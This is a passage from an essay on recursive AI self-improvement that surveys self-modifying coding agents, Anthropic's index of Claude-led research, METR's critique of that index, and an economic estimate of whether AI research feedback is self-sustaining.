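Both machines still follow rules for improvement that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin machine's method for generating improvement instructions is fixed and handcrafted, so its progress depends on agents that are better at coding also being better at modifying themselves. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that became better at marking essays would not become better at editing its own software as a result. *Hyperagents* therefore extends the Darwin machine so that agents can also modify the procedures they use to propose and apply changes, including on tasks other than coding.

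Other systems change different parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while running, so one run can contain several versions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) discusses Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration strategy but leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. Scoring only the coding agent's code would therefore show no growth.

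*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* separates the parts of the Darwin machine that change, the agents' code and the archive, from fixed resources such as the language model and test feedback. As long as those resources stay the same and programs can use them, one unchanging program could in principle simulate the entire lineage. This resembles the earlier argument that a self-rewriting program still computes a single policy. The result limits what the lineage could compute, but not how much faster or more reliable a later agent could be within that limit.

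### How much of the work AI does

AI developers keep changing their language models, and their figures describe whole organisations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says this has not happened yet. In September 2026, the company published an index of how close this is to happening.

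Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

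According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages. Anthropic notes in its September post that its own models made the ratings, so they were rating the contribution of models like themselves, using records their developer selected. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems comparable to that of its employees. This should make such figures easier to check.

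Even an accurate share would not show how fast progress is. Suppose every task counts equally, and in February people lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. Claude's share would rise to 26% by August if it took over 25 of the people's tasks, with no change in the total amount of work. Its share would also be 26% if people still led 99 tasks and Claude led 35, but the company would be doing a third more work. The index would be the same even if the extra tasks were useless. The index also does not score the February and August versions of Claude separately, so some of the rise could come from staff learning to delegate.

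Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, uses a different test, a sustained twofold acceleration, which concerns the pace of progress instead of the share of work. If a capability score had been rising by 15 points a year, for example, it would have to rise by 30 a year for long enough to rule out a single lucky release. This test is closer to what the premise requires, but the pace might double because of more computers. The doubling could also be a single jump to a new, steady pace, while the premise requires improvement to lead to further improvement.

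A lineage could also be speeding itself up without passing such a test. If its yearly gains were 15, 18, 22, 26 and 31 points, each would be about a fifth larger than the last, but the pace would not double until the fifth year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a quantity like an epidemic's reproduction number. If the number is above 1, each development cycle amplifies improvements from earlier cycles. This can begin at any level of capability and before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1.

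METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, has questioned how Anthropic judges acceleration. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an earlier report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR notes that similar staff surveys have given poorly calibrated answers. It also thinks the company's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

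### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure feedback directly. They ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute don't grow. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to full automation.

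The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a new method needs half as much, A doubles. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. More efficient methods produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better methods, but each discovery may also make the next one harder.

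The strength of the combined feedback is an elasticity, the percentage by which A's rate of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, A grows exponentially. This case is close to the proportionality thesis, but it concerns the rate of improvement rather than the quality of the best successor. The table shows three cases in which A starts at 1 and initially rises by 1 per year.

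| Years | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Only the last column shows self-sustaining acceleration. The infinite value shows that the elasticity could not stay at 1.2 for five years. In the first column, progress slows in percentage terms but has no ceiling, so an elasticity below 1 does not mean that it will stop.

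For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors, which has to exceed 1:

- The *return to research* is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- The *effect of efficiency on capabilities* is about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on this estimate tripling A adds about 7 points.
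- The *effect of capabilities on research* is the percentage by which research productivity rises when the index rises by one point.

The third factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the speedups AI engineers report that it has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is about 0.6, so on these figures AI progress would not accelerate without growing inputs. They say the effect appears to have been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

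Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that A grows tenfold each year when it includes every stage of development. With the other figures unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If A grew 2.5 times a year, another rate they cite, the threshold would be 18%. The 9% is also uncertain because it depends on people's reports of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

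The method avoids one problem with intelligence scores, because whether A accelerates doesn't depend on the units used for capabilities. If someone doubled the number of points on the capabilities index, each point would have half the effect on research, but tripling A would add twice as many points, so the product of the two factors would be unchanged. A claim that capabilities themselves are accelerating would still depend on the units.

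The result depends on what counts as the system. The calculation holds computing resources fixed, but better models also earn money that companies can spend on more computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the total. Research feedback alone contributes 0.6, so economic loops that add more than 0.4 would push the total above 1. The self-improving system would then include customers and investors, and it would probably respond more slowly.

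Feedback above 1 may also last only a short time. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total computing to 55% of the original amount, and further improvements to it can't cut the total below 50%. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the first stage too. Shortages of experimental computing, data or human judgement could have the same effect.

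### Using these measures in the premise

One could restate the self-improvement premise with one of these measures in place of intelligence. The most promising version would claim that the rate at which AI gets better at AI research rises at least in proportion to its ability to do that research. Researchers can test this claim with real data, and the feedback estimate directly addresses the link question.

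This version would still leave a gap in the risk argument. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. These resemble G and H in Chalmers's two-capacity argument. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not, for instance because broad skills require data that better algorithms cannot supply. Anyone arguing that AI is dangerous would therefore need separate evidence that a machine that excels at AI research also gains the abilities that would make it hard to control.

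The restated premise would also apply to fewer systems. Υ is defined for any machine that fits its framework, including machines nobody has built. The Darwin and Huxley scores apply to coding agents on particular benchmarks, and Anthropic's index applies to the work of one company. The feedback estimate relies on a few years of data from an industry in which people do much of the research. A product of 0.6 in 2026 is weak evidence of what the product would be for a machine far more capable than any researcher, the case Good and Chalmers had in mind.

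The feedback estimate also includes human labour. Self-sustaining acceleration must not require human labour to grow, but it can still depend on a fixed number of people. A product above 1 therefore would not show that an AI system could build its successor alone. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either, because machines that did all the research could still run into diminishing returns.

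More data would improve the estimates, but the companies hold most of it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". It considers existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking other indicators, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A company that spent more on computers and less on researchers would probably be automating its research, and accountants could check that figure without relying on a model's assessment of its own work.
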